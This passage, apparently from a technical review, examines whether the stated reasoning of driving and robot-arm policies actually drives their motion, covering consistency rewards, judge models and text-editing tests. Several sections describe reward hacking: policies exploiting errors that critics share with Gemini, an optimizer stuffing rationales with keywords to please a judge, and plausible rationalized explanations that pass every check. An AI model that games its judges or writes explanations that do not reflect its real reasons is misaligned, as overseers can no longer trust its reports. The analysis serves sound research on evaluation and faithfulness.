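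Training with this reward left overall consistency at 43.9%, almost the same as with the trajectory reward alone. Foutter and colleagues count this against the method, but Gemini's score doesn't measure whether the policy depends on its text, which is what the swaps reward. The policy may have learned to depend on its text while still describing scenes badly, which would make it more faithful but no more consistent. Or the reward may have failed. The average value of r_swap before and after training would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

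The other reward for influence did worse than no reinforcement learning, with 25.0%. It rewarded the policy when its text made its own trajectory more probable than the image alone did. The formula may explain this poor result. It adds up the differences over all 24 waypoints and multiplies by 10 before applying tanh, so a total difference of 0.3 gives a reward of 0.995 out of 1. The planner had never learned to output waypoints without text before them, so nearly any text might reach that level, and good and bad reasoning would then get almost the same reward. Anwar and colleagues, whose influence reward worked better, compared each text with other texts for the same prompt.

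### Gemini on both sides of the test

Gemini wrote the explanations used in the planner's supervised training, labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio, and scored the final policies. If Gemini systematically misses some kind of inconsistency, Pinocchio will learn to miss it too, the policy will earn reward for exploiting that error, and Gemini will score the result as consistent.

The arrangement has some value as a test because the policy trained against Pinocchio, not directly against Gemini, and a policy can learn to score well with one critic without scoring well with a closely related one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that optimizing a language model for one reward model could fail to raise its score on another trained on the same data. The Pinocchio policy did improve by Gemini's judgment, so it wasn't merely exploiting quirks of the small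 critic. But this improvement doesn't rule out that the policy exploited errors the critic inherited from Gemini. When Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models, some kinds of reward hacking survived because all the models made similar mistakes.

No amount of comparison between such judges can reveal an error they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a short argument. Write each judge's score as the true quality of an output plus that judge's error. For any amount h that varies from one output to another,

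score = quality + error = (quality + h) + (error − h)

If every judge overrates vague justifications by h, the scores are the same as if vague justifications really were better by h. We can only tell these cases apart with evidence from outside the group of judges.

Nobody has measured how large the effect is here. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a related bias in chat models in *Preference Leakage*. They trained pairs of student models on text from two different large models, then had those large models judge the students against each other. Their score is the percentage by which the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average from both judges. If one judge gives its student 60% and the other gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the student's score is 20%. The mean score was 23.6% for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was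 a different model from the same series as the one that wrote the training text, and to 5.2% when the large model had supplied only preferences between answers. It was about zero for students of GPT-4o and a Llama model.

The preferences-only case is closest to Pinocchio's reward. All six policies in the German test learned their wording from Gemini's explanations, so that source of bias should affect them about equally. The policies differ in their reward, and only Pinocchio's came from Gemini's verdicts. The reference texts for the grading baseline also came from Gemini, which probably helped that policy too. A moderate bias could explain Pinocchio's 3.9-point lead over the grading baseline. It is much less likely to explain the 18-point lead over the trajectory reward, some of which must reflect better descriptions.

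The comparison with human annotators doesn't remove this doubt, because they labelled records made before the reinforcement learning began. They never judged outputs from the final policies, which had been trained to satisfy the critic. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows how a small validation set can mislead. A judge tuned on 15 cases agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. In the same project, an automatic optimizer exploited the judge's preference for certain keywords by adding a stock preamble full of them to every rationale. Foutter and colleagues don't describe tuning Gemini's prompt on their 100 records, so they may have avoided overfitting the judge to a small sample, but their setup invites the same kind of exploitation.

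A few hundred human judgments of the final outputs would have helped a good deal, as would a held-out monitor from another developer. A program could have done part of the check between labels and trajectory by computing speed and direction from the waypoints.

### The hazard test

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help mainly in rare situations. They took 66 German scenes and had Gemini insert a hazard into each camera image, such as a fire on the road, a car driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. They compared each policy's output on the original and the altered image. Gemini scored from 0 to 2 how well the text identified the hazard, how sensible the trajectory was as a reaction, and how consistent the two were with each other and with the hazard. Only a 2 counted as a success.

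The paper reports success rates, which correspond to these numbers of scenes:

| Policy | Text responds | Trajectory responds | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Text graded against a reference | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trajectory reward only | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

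Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes, not 66, perhaps because Gemini could return "unknown" when it couldn't identify the change. The paper's abstract presents the overall result as a 1.6-fold improvement over a leading policy, which is five scenes against three. If the two policies were equally good, a gap of two or more scenes would appear in about six out of ten tests like this. The trajectory column is somewhat better evidence that Pinocchio's policy reacts to hazards more often, but the paper describes no control, such as inserting a harmless object, to show how much the trajectories change without a hazard. The researchers describe the figures as a directional signal because none of the policies had trained on generated images.

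The hazard test has a more basic problem as a test of faithfulness. The definition requires changing the text and seeing whether the motion follows, but this test changes the image, which feeds both the text and the motion. Policy A would pass because it would write "slow down for the cyclist" and brake as soon as the cyclist appeared.

The results hint that the policy also uses the direct route, which bypasses the text. The Pinocchio-trained policy's trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes, but its text correctly identified the hazard and stated a fitting reaction in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the car reacted to something that its text had missed or described poorly. Some of those texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely, and a vague warning could still have influenced the motion. But this pattern would be hard to get if the trajectory depended only on the text.

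### Do stricter checks close the loopholes?

Foutter and colleagues argue that checking only the final step can miss bad reasoning in the middle, and that each additional check catches more of it. They are right about the text itself. A rule that compares only maneuver and trajectory would accept "the road is clear, so yield" followed by braking. Their checks should reject it, along with any justification that mentions a traffic light that isn't in the image. After training on these checks, the policy's text describes the scene and predicts the motion better, which is useful to an operator even if the text is a rationalization.

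Better text might also make the policy more faithful indirectly. After supervised training, the planner's description fit the image only 48% of the time, and training would do little to make a network rely on text that is wrong so often. If the text becomes more accurate, relying on it would cause fewer errors, and later training could strengthen the connection between the text and the actions. This is speculation, but it is probably the best reason to think that stricter checks improve more than the explanations.

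The most important loophole remains, though. The car that brakes for the van but writes about the cyclist passes all five checks, because the cyclist is in the image, the description mentions the cyclist, the justification follows, the label is "yield" and the car slows down. More checks of this kind would rule out the clumsier rationalizations but leave the plausible ones. They may also remove a useful warning sign. When a car brakes correctly while its text describes an empty road, a reader can see that the text isn't in control. Once training has taught the policy to mention something visible and relevant, the reader loses that sign, whether or not the text has gained any control.

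A reward based on a judge's opinion also needs a check from outside the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model rewarded according to an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. In Foutter and colleagues' training, the recorded drives provide such a check on the trajectory, but nothing provides one for the justification, since no recording contains the real reason for a policy's action.

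An intervention can supply some of that missing evidence, and Foutter and colleagues already had one in the swap formula they used as a reward. The formula would work just as well as a measurement. Applying it to all six trained policies, on scenes none of them had trained on, would show whether the Pinocchio policy's trajectory depends on its text any more than the other policies' trajectories do.

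## CoRAct and Do What You Say: changing the action while the text stays fixed

A policy trained with Pinocchio can raise its reward by changing its words, its motion or both. Two robot-arm systems allow only the motion to change. CoRAct, the system in *From Reasoning to Action*, freezes the network that writes the text before applying any reward for agreement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu and colleagues use their check to choose among several motions after the policy has written its plan, not to train the policy.

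### What freezing the text changes

Freezing the text leaves only the action term of the GRPO update:

A × ∇ log π(action | text, observation)

Freezing the text makes a large difference in the invented braking example, where the policy at first writes "brake" 40% of the time and brakes 95% of the time after either text. If training can change both the text and the action, the policy soon stops writing "go", so after 1,000 updates it would still brake about 91% of the time after "go". If the text is frozen, the policy keeps writing "go" in 60% of its attempts and loses reward whenever it then brakes. After about 80 updates, it brakes only 5% of the time after "go", so Policy A has become Policy B.

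But this scene called for braking. Agreement between words and motion rose from 41% to 96%, while the share of attempts in which the car brakes fell from 95% to 42%. With the text frozen, the reward trains the policy to follow its words even when they are wrong.

Freezing the text therefore suits systems whose text is more reliable than their motion. Wu and colleagues had evidence that this was true of their policy. On ten familiar tasks, it wrote the right plan every time, and most failures came from carrying out the plan.

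### CoRAct: training only the starting noise

CoRAct's text consists mostly of numbers. The text before each short burst of motion gives how far the gripper will move and turn, whether it will be open or closed, and a waypoint, the point in the camera image where the gripper should end up. An action decoder then refines random noise into eight steps of motion. Different starting noise gives a different motion, even with the same image and text.

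After supervised training, the researchers freeze the text generator and the decoder and train a small module that picks the starting noise. This noise normally comes from a fixed bell curve, but the module uses one whose center and width depend on the image and the text. For each scene, the module draws eight samples, and the frozen decoder turns each into a motion.

One reward measures how closely the motion matches the stated movement:

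R_movement = −Σ λ_k × ‖actual_k − stated_k‖ / τ_k

The sum runs over translation, rotation and the gripper command. Each τ puts its error on a common scale, and each λ sets its weight. The other reward concerns the expected result:

R_waypoint = exp(−d / τ_u)

To compute d, another part of the frozen network predicts the next camera image from the current view and the candidate motion. A detector finds the gripper in the predicted image, and d is its distance in pixels from the stated waypoint. The image predictor does not receive the text, because it could then draw the gripper at the stated waypoint regardless of the motion. GRPO then trains the module on a weighted sum of the two rewards.

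The motion came to match the text much more closely:

| Rewards used | Position error | Gripper agreement | Waypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 cm | 69.8% | 6.00 pixels |
| Movement only | 0.209 cm | 87.7% | 2.90 pixels |
| Waypoint only | 0.232 cm | 85.2% | 2.71 pixels |
| Both | 0.171 cm | 91.8% | 0.54 pixels |

The rewards couldn't have produced these gains by changing the text, because the text generator was frozen. The gripper figure probably matters most in practice. A two-millimeter difference rarely determines whether a grasp works, but a gripper that stays open when it should close will miss the object. The waypoint error is weaker evidence, because it comes from the predicted image. Some of the improvement may come from motions that reduce the error in that image without bringing the real gripper closer to the waypoint.

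Task success rose less. On VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that require some general knowledge, the policy succeeded 39.2% of the time without text, 47.5% with text and 51.8% with both rewards added. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the figures were 68.6%, 73.5% and 75.5%. Adding text improved success about twice as much as adding the rewards did. Each figure comes from about 500 trials, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gains from the rewards, 4.3 and 2.0 points, could be partly due to chance.

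### Does CoRAct's motion follow its text?

During the noise training, the researchers used reference text, which a program had computed from the recorded demonstrations, instead of the policy's own text. This avoids the problem in the braking example, because the reference always describes a motion that worked. But it also means that matching the text and copying the demonstration earn nearly the same reward. In principle, the noise module could ignore the text and learn from the images how the demonstrator usually moved, just as *Alpamayo-R1* could learn from the images when a human driver would brake. That seems less likely here, because the text gives the exact movement, which the module couldn't work out as precisely from the images.

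A test with corrected text provides better evidence. CoRAct had trained only on successful demonstrations, so it often wrote unreliable text after something went wrong. On two VLABench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, revised the stated movement when it was wrong, and the policy received the new text.

| | Inserting a flower | Handling a chemistry tube |
|---|---|---|
| No rewards, own text | 24% | 22% |
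| With rewards, own text | 26% | 30% |
| No rewards, corrected text | 52% | 40% |
| With rewards, corrected text | 66% | 52% |

The correction changed only the text, so the higher success rates are good evidence that the motion depends on the text. Correction raised success by 28 and 18 percentage points without the consistency rewards and by 40 and 22 points with them, so much of this dependence existed before the rewards. The rewards may have strengthened it, but each figure comes from about 50 trials, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers tried only helpful corrections, so the result doesn't show whether the arm would follow a stated movement that didn't suit the scene.

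CoRAct's text is closer to a command than an explanation. To save time on a real arm, the researchers replaced normal text generation with small output layers that predicted the joint movements and the waypoint, and fixed rules that put those numbers into a template. CoRAct succeeded in 47% to 63% of trials on three real-robot tasks, compared with 27% to 57% for π0.5, a policy without this kind of text.

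Numbers like these contain no reasons, so there is little for the policy to rationalize. *From Reasoning to Action* leaves subgoals and longer plans to future work. For a plan like "slow down for the cyclist", freezing the text would stop the reward from distorting the reason, but wouldn't make the reason true.

### Do What You Say: choosing a motion after the plan

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a predecessor of π0.5, to write plans in ordinary language. The policy lists the steps of a task, records which ones it has finished and writes the next one, such as "pick up the alphabet soup". It then moves the arm until it switches back to writing.

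At each new step, the method samples ten action sequences for the same text and runs each in its own copy of a simulator. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives the stated step, an image from the beginning of the task and two images of the simulated result, and judges whether the result fulfils the step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes, which may not be the best of the ten.

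The check improved success on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. These figures are for the policy trained on the largest set of demonstrations, with 50 trials per task:

| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | about 90% | 97% |
| Rephrased instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
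| Thirteen new combinations of learned skills | 38% | 53% |

The gains varied widely by task. Success rose from 30% to 82% when the robot had to put cream cheese and tomato sauce in a basket, but only from 2% to 4% with milk and tomato sauce. Selection can't help when none of the candidates is good. If each candidate has a 30% chance of being right, at least one of ten will be right 97% of the time, compared with 10% of the time if each has a 1% chance.

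The method could also predict outcomes perfectly in these tests, because it used the same simulator the robot worked in, and after each choice the researchers set all the copies to the end state of the chosen sequence. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either would add to the judge's errors. Wu and colleagues didn't test the method on a real robot.

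### Problems that remain when the text is fixed

A frozen text generator keeps whatever it learned from its labels. If those labels contain explanations written in hindsight, as in *Alpamayo-R1*, the policy may already write reasons that merely suit the expected motion. As a precaution, Wu and colleagues asked Gemini to write each plan from the task goal alone, "without examining the video", and to use the video only to find when each step ended. This is a good idea because a plan based only on the goal can't have been fitted to the details of a recorded motion. But Gemini received the video in the same prompt, so nothing enforced the instruction.

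Selection can also make a judge's errors more important. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o had trouble detecting whether the gripper was touching an object, and became less accurate when objects hid one another. Suppose it passes 90% of good sequences and 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the candidates are good, then 79% of those that pass are good. If only 5% are good, the share drops to 32%, so most of those that pass are bad. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that something passes, but doesn't improve these percentages.

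Other methods rank the candidates instead of accepting the first that passes. *DiVeR* (2026) gives the general form, in which the robot executes

a* = argmax over i of f(s, a_i)

Here, s is the situation, a_i is a candidate motion and f is the verifier's score. The highest score can reflect a good motion or a large overestimate. If all candidates are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates and 1.54 with ten.

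A poor judge can cancel the benefit of selection. Wu and colleagues also tested V-GPS, an earlier method that uses a learned critic to rank short pieces of motion. On the new combinations of skills, π0 succeeded 16% of the time with or without it. Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, found no gain from an off-the-shelf model that judged the next action in simulated household tasks. After they trained a verifier on synthetic mistakes, success rose from 65% to 71% on one set of tasks and from 44% to 49% on another. GPT-4o may have worked for Wu and colleagues without special training because it could see the result of each motion, while the verifier in *Think Twice, Act Once* had to judge an action before it happened.

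Singhi and colleagues' method also doesn't hold the text fixed. It samples several pairs of reasoning and action and selects one pair. Their verifier evaluates whether the action is correct, but a consistency check used in the same way could select the pair whose words best fit a motion chosen for other reasons. The policy would then produce rationalized text even without being trained on the check. Wu and colleagues avoid this by generating the plan first and comparing only motions generated from it.

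### Retraining on the selected motions

Checking every decision takes a lot of computation, so developers have a reason to train the policy on the motions that the check selected. Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) did this in *Verify, Act, Distill* with SmolVLA, a robot policy that writes no plan. The policy generated eight candidate motions, a verifier scored them, and the simulated robot executed an average weighted by the scores. After ten episodes per task, they trained the policy on the motions from the successful episodes. Its success rate with a single motion and no verifier rose from 54.1% to 70.6%, compared with 76.4% for the original policy with eight candidates and the verifier. Training on the policy's own successes without the verifier gave 63.7%.

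The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on the starting noise, which is similar to CoRAct's method, with the verifier's ranking as the reward. It reached only 58.1% with the same ten episodes. Copying selected motions can therefore be preferable when data is scarce.

For a policy that writes text, this retraining can restore the pressure that the frozen text had removed. Suppose the policy in the braking example makes one attempt per scene, and developers keep every attempt in which text and motion agree:

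- "brake" followed by braking: 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38
- "go" followed by driving on: 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03

"Brake" appears in 93% (0.38 / 0.41) of the kept attempts. Training the whole policy to reproduce these attempts shifts its text from 40% to 93% "brake" but hardly changes how often it brakes, which goes from 95% to 93%. Only 7% of the kept attempts could teach it to drive on after "go". Filtering the data has much the same effect as a consistency reward, even though the training formula doesn't include one.

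Sampling several motions for each text weakens this effect. With ten tries, the policy finds a motion that matches "go" about 40% of the time, so "brake" appears in 62% of the kept examples instead of 93%. With enough tries, the policy would find a match for every text, and the mix of texts would stay the same. Developers can also train only on the motion and leave the text out of the loss, but the text can still change if the part that generates it shares weights with the part that produces the motion. Hiratsuka and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights in the action decoder. The same restriction in a policy that writes plans would leave the text generator unchanged.

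Retraining also passes the verifier's biases on to the policy. The verifier in *Verify, Act, Distill* had learned to favor motions close to recorded ones, and the researchers warn that the policy may drift towards that style and produce less varied candidates. Five of the 40 tasks had worse results after retraining. The method has no validation step to restore the old policy if performance drops.

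### Paying for the check in training or at run time

Most of the work in CoRAct comes before deployment. The researchers had to train the image predictor and the gripper detector, then run 2,500 updates with eight candidate motions per scene. Once deployed, the policy generates one motion and no longer needs a judge, but it also has no check that could catch a mismatch between text and motion in a new scene.

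Do What You Say makes the opposite trade-off. It needs no training beyond that of the policy itself, and developers can replace the judge at any time, but the average time per step rises from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten. These averages understate the delay. Each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, but the queries run in the background while the simulator works on other candidates, and the average spreads the delay over many steps. A real arm would probably have to wait before each new part of the task until a candidate passed.

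A small verifier trained for the job can be much faster. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared several ways of choosing between two candidate motions:

| Method | Median time per decision |
|---|---|
| One motion, no verifier | 681 ms |
| Small trained verifier | 718 ms |
| GPT-6 as verifier | 7.4 s |
| GPT-5 as verifier | 27.7 s |

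The times include running the simulator and, for the two large models, waiting for the network. The small verifier, which has fewer than a million parameters, raised success from 78.8% to 82.3% on four simulated tasks, and from 67 to 101 out of 150 trials on a real arm. Neither large model did better in simulation. But Hsieh and colleagues needed a separate verifier for each task, and in simulation they trained each one on the outcomes of 100 trial runs.

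Their verifier also predicts whether the task will succeed and receives no text, so it shows that a run-time check can be fast, but not that a fast check can compare a plan with a motion. A small consistency verifier would need its own labelled examples of matching and mismatched plans, so it would learn the labellers' errors, as Pinocchio may have done.

Developers can also do some of the slow work in advance. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) describes a system that generates and stores rephrasings of the instruction when the robot starts up, because running a large model during control takes a lot of computation and can make the motion jerky. This works when the instruction stays the same throughout a task, but a stated plan changes as the robot moves, so the system can't prepare its check at startup.

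Cars have less time to spare than robot arms. *Alpamayo-R1* already had almost no time left for each decision, so even the 37 milliseconds added by the small verifier and second candidate would be too much without faster hardware or shorter text. For driving, a method like CoRAct's, which checks during training, looks more practical than choosing among motions while the car is driving.

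## Changing the text to see whether the robot follows it

CoRAct's researchers inserted only helpful corrections into its text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* describes a more thorough test, in which researchers in Melbourne gave both correct and incorrect text to DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm policy from earlier sections.

### Right text and wrong text

DeepThinkVLA has 2.9 billion parameters. Every ten simulation steps, it receives a new image, writes a short text about the objects and the next movement, and outputs ten movements. These movements can depend on the image, the operator's instruction and the text. The researchers wrote a program called the entity swap, which replaces every object name in a passage with another from a list of 29. For example, it changes "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". It can edit the instruction or the policy's own text.

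They ran the test on LIBERO-Goal, ten simulated tasks that share one scene and one set of objects. The image fits all ten tasks equally well, so only language can tell the policy which one to do. Each figure below comes from 600 attempts:

| Instruction | Policy's text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Its own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
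| Objects swapped | Text it writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The wrong instruction reduced success by 85.8 percentage points, and inserting the right text recovered 47.8 of them. To get that text, the researchers ran the policy on the current image with the correct instruction, kept the text and discarded the movements. They then ran it again with the wrong instruction and the saved text, so the correct instruction could affect the arm only through the text. If the text had no influence, as in Policy A, inserting it would have changed nothing. Success rose on all ten tasks, but very unevenly. It went from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

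Before running this condition, the researchers registered their prediction that the right text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. They thought the text, not the instruction, determined which object the arm went for. The actual gap was 38.0 points. The instruction probably also affects the motion directly, as the camera input does. But some of the gap may arise because two contradictory texts disrupt the policy, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

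Swapping the objects in the text while leaving the instruction correct lowered the success rate by 20.8 points, and the arm still did the right task in more than three quarters of attempts. Many of the swapped names belong to objects that aren't in the scene, which leaves the arm with nothing to reach for, so the high success rate doesn't show that it mostly ignored the text. The researchers inspected five attempts at turning on the stove. In three, the text named an absent object (a basket, a moka pot or milk), and the policy turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the arm went for it and failed the task. Five attempts at one task are too few to establish the pattern, but they suggest that the average understates the text's effect when it names something the arm can act on.

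### Where the effect was weaker

The researchers had earlier swapped objects in the text on all four parts of LIBERO. The cost was 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, but only 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. (The figure of 20.8 comes from a later run in a rebuilt software environment.)

These differences fit how much each set of tasks depends on language. In LIBERO-Spatial, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction only specifies which of two identical bowls to move. In LIBERO-Long, eight of the nine scenes have a single task, so a policy that recognizes the scene can choose the right task without the instruction. LIBERO-Object also has one task per scene, always to put some object in a basket. A policy could learn which object goes with which scene, though the researchers didn't test whether this one had.

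The researchers report a repair figure only for LIBERO-Goal. They also ran the repair condition on the other three sets, but they had no comparison runs in the same software environment, so they followed a rule they had set in advance and didn't report those results.

Some simple controls are missing. Inserted text reaches the policy with its opening and closing markers doubled, which doesn't happen when the policy writes normally. When the researchers reinserted the policy's own text at a single moment, the first movement changed by at most 0.024, where its largest component was 0.092. They didn't measure how the doubling affects success over whole attempts. Doubled markers contain no information about the stove, so they can't explain why the arm went back to it, but they could make the 47.8 points somewhat too high or too low. There was also no test of empty text with the wrong instruction,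 so one can't tell how much of the recovery came from adding the right text and how much from removing the wrong one.

DeepThinkVLA seems to have acquired this dependence without a consistency reward. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning text, followed by reinforcement learning based on whether the robot completes the task. The paper argues that adding reasoning text to the image and instruction makes movements much easier to learn, because the text removes ambiguity from the instruction. That would explain why a policy learns to use its text. The Melbourne experiment tested only the finished policy, so it doesn't show which stage of training produced the dependence or what effect a consistency reward would have had.

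### Another edit to the same policy

*When Reasoning Helps Action* tested a different edit to DeepThinkVLA's text, reversing the stated action, for instance from "grasp" to "release". This had almost none of the intended effect. The arm's approach to the object changed by 0.1 mm. The gripper command differed from the original in 18.8% of the short bursts of movement, compared with 18.6% when the researchers deleted the text and 22.2% when they replaced it with gibberish. The text did affect the gripper, but reversing the stated action changed the gripper command about as often as deleting the text.

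The policy may use its text only for what it can't get from the image, which would make the two results easier to reconcile. The image shows whether the gripper is around an object, which is most of what the policy needs to decide when to close the gripper, but not whether the operator wants the stove or the cream cheese. The experiments also measure different things. The edit to "release" was scored on single bursts of movement, whereas an attempt on LIBERO-Goal can last 300 steps, so the policy may receive 30 edited texts, and small shifts after each could add up to a different destination.

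Other policies may follow their text more closely. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* cites a test of GraspVLA, another robot-arm policy, in which the text was for one task and the instruction was for another. The arm did the text's task in 94.20% of trials and never did the instructed one.

### Policies that hardly need their text

Instead of editing the text, researchers can cut it short. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, worked on speeding up the embodied chain-of-thought policy of Zawalski and colleagues, which writes its text in a fixed series of parts. To measure what they call action faithfulness, they forced the policy to output an action after only the first *i* parts and compared it with the action after the full text:

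AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

A_i is the early action, A is the final one, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences across the dimensions of movement. A large value suggests that the action depends on the reasoning the policy hadn't yet written. Over 1,000 steps on LIBERO, the value was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning, meaning that the arm made nearly the same movement without it. Duan and colleagues think this is because the policy started out as OpenVLA, which had learned to move without writing anything.

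A low value is better evidence than a high one, because the formula measures how far the action moved but not whether it moved in a direction that fits the missing text. A policy that is only disrupted when its text breaks off halfway will therefore look faithful. Even a low value can mislead, because each movement is small and a slight difference can matter if it recurs at every step.

Duan and colleagues also built a version that acts on stored text while it writes new text in the background. It succeeded in 77.5% of LIBERO trials, compared with 70.3% for the original, and cut the time per step from about 5 seconds to 0.7. The arm evidently doesn't need fresh text for every movement. But in the robot recordings they analysed, only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next, so the stored text was usually still correct. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima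 and Ota (2026) argue that text plans are generally only weakly connected to the movement needed at a given moment, because one sentence has to cover many bursts of movement.

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, a student project for a Stanford course, Wang tested a 4-billion-parameter driving model with and without reasoning. Its output format is much the same as that of Foutter and colleagues' planner. On the 336 scenes where both versions output all 24 waypoints, their average trajectory errors were almost identical, at 6.840 m and 6.841 m. The overall average error was higher with reasoning (6.33 m) than without it (4.31 m), but Wang found that this gap was an artefact. Without reasoning, the model often stopped before the last waypoint, and the error then covered only the near part of the route, which is easier to predict.

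Wang suggests that the way the model was built explains much of this. The reasoning took up about 112 of some 2,293 tokens and mainly chose a maneuver, without working out where the car should go. Two different paths can also be equally far from the human driver's, so equal errors don't mean equal trajectories. The text did slightly shift the probabilities of the waypoint digits. The comparison used a different prompt for each version, and the model had never trained on the prompt without reasoning. The project is therefore a useful warning about measurement, but only weak evidence about driving models in general.

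*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* offers indirect evidence from Alpamayo 1.5. To make the model smaller, researchers removed the parts that seemed least important for writing its reasoning, for producing its trajectory, or for both. They then tested how well each smaller model answered questions about driving scenes and how close the best of six trajectories came to the human driver's:

| Share removed | Parts kept for | Questions answered correctly | Trajectory error |
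|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% | 0.842 m |
| 24% | Text and motion | 68.8% | 0.950 m |
| 24% | Motion only | 37.0% | 1.008 m |
| 24% | Text only | 30.2% | 1.584 m |
| 30% | Text and motion | 47.4% | 1.237 m |
| 30% | Motion only | 1.6% | 2.822 m |
| 30% | Text only | 27.0% | 5.151 m |

With 24% removed, the model pruned for motion alone scored no better on questions about the scene than the 37.6% it would get by always answering "yes", yet its trajectories were only about 6% worse than those of the model that could still answer them. Good driving apparently doesn't require the ability to answer such questions. With 30% removed, that model's answers and trajectories both collapsed, which the paper calls consistent with the motion depending on the reasoning. But the same network also processes the images, so pruning can ruin both without one causing the other. The model pruned for text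 alone drove worst of the three, although it reproduced the original model's reasoning better than the one pruned for motion. None of these comparisons changes the text while leaving the network intact, so the edits by Manalu and colleagues remain the better evidence on this model.

### What an edit can reveal

Editing often produces text that the policy would never write. After one swap, DeepThinkVLA received the sentence "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." If the arm then fails, it may have followed the sentence, or the nonsense may have disrupted it. Language-model researchers have two ways to deal with this. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits with a known target answer and counts only changes to that answer, not every drop in performance. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a placebo, an edit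 that preserves the meaning and should leave the answer unchanged. A robot test can combine the two by counting how often the arm goes to the cream cheese when the new text names it, and comparing that with what happens after a harmless rewording.

As the Alpamayo 1.5 example showed, a policy may follow edited text that it doesn't normally need. The Melbourne experiment shows that text can steer the arm, but not that the policy needed the text when the instruction was correct. Deleting the text would help settle this. But missing text is an unusual input for a policy that has always written something, so a change in motion after deletion is harder to interpret than no change.

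When an edit has no effect, the images may have been enough to determine the action. A driving policy that still brakes behind a stopped van after someone replaces "brake" with "keep your speed" is doing the right thing, and training shouldn't remove that behavior. A fair test needs scenes with at least two safe options, such as an obstacle the car could pass on either side. If the car ignores the edit there, that is stronger evidence that the policy doesn't follow its text.

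Editing the plan also doesn't test the stated reason. Take the car that brakes for a van and writes about a cyclist. Changing "slow down for the cyclist" to "slow down for the van" shouldn't change the motion of any policy, faithful or not, because the plan is still to slow down. To find out what the car is braking for, the tester has to remove the van from the image, keep the sentence about the cyclist, and see whether the car still brakes. If it no longer brakes, the van affected the motion through the direct route from the camera. Testing explanations of the kind Alpamayo writes therefore requires both text edits and image edits.

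### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how a consistency reward changes the effect of editing a policy's text. An experiment to measure this would start from one supervised policy and train some copies with a task reward alone and others with the same task reward plus a consistency reward. Everything else would stay the same, including the data, the number of updates and the freedom to change both text and motion. Each version would need several training runs. Wang did only one run per reward, and the policies hardly changed from their starting point, so the small differences between them couldn't be interpreted.

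The researchers would then edit the text of the original policy and of every trained copy, on the same new scenes:

- reinsert the policy's own text, to measure what the act of inserting does
- reword it without changing the plan
- delete it
- replace it with a different plan that is safe and possible in the scene

The main measurement would be

edit effect = P(motion carries out the new plan, after the new plan) − P(motion carries out the new plan, after the reworded original)

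The subtraction removes the cases in which the robot would have taken the new action anyway. In a simulator, a program can check whether the robot carried out the plan, so no judge model is needed. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) similarly tests language models only on tasks in which a fixed rule derives the decision from the intermediate step, so every edit has one correct result. It tests both corrections to wrong steps and changes to right ones. A robot experiment should do the same, since a policy might respond to one and not the other.

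The comparison has to hold task success equal, because an arm that starts to follow "pick up the soup" but drops it counts as not having followed the text. A consistency reward that makes the arm more skilful will therefore raise the edit effect, even if the arm depends on its text no more than before. Researchers could save each policy at intervals during training and compare copies with similar success rates, choosing them before looking at any edit results. They should also score every scene, including those where the policy's original text was wrong. A consistency reward may change how often the text is right, so scoring only the scenes with correct text would compare the policies on different scenes.

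With invented numbers, the possible outcomes might look like this:

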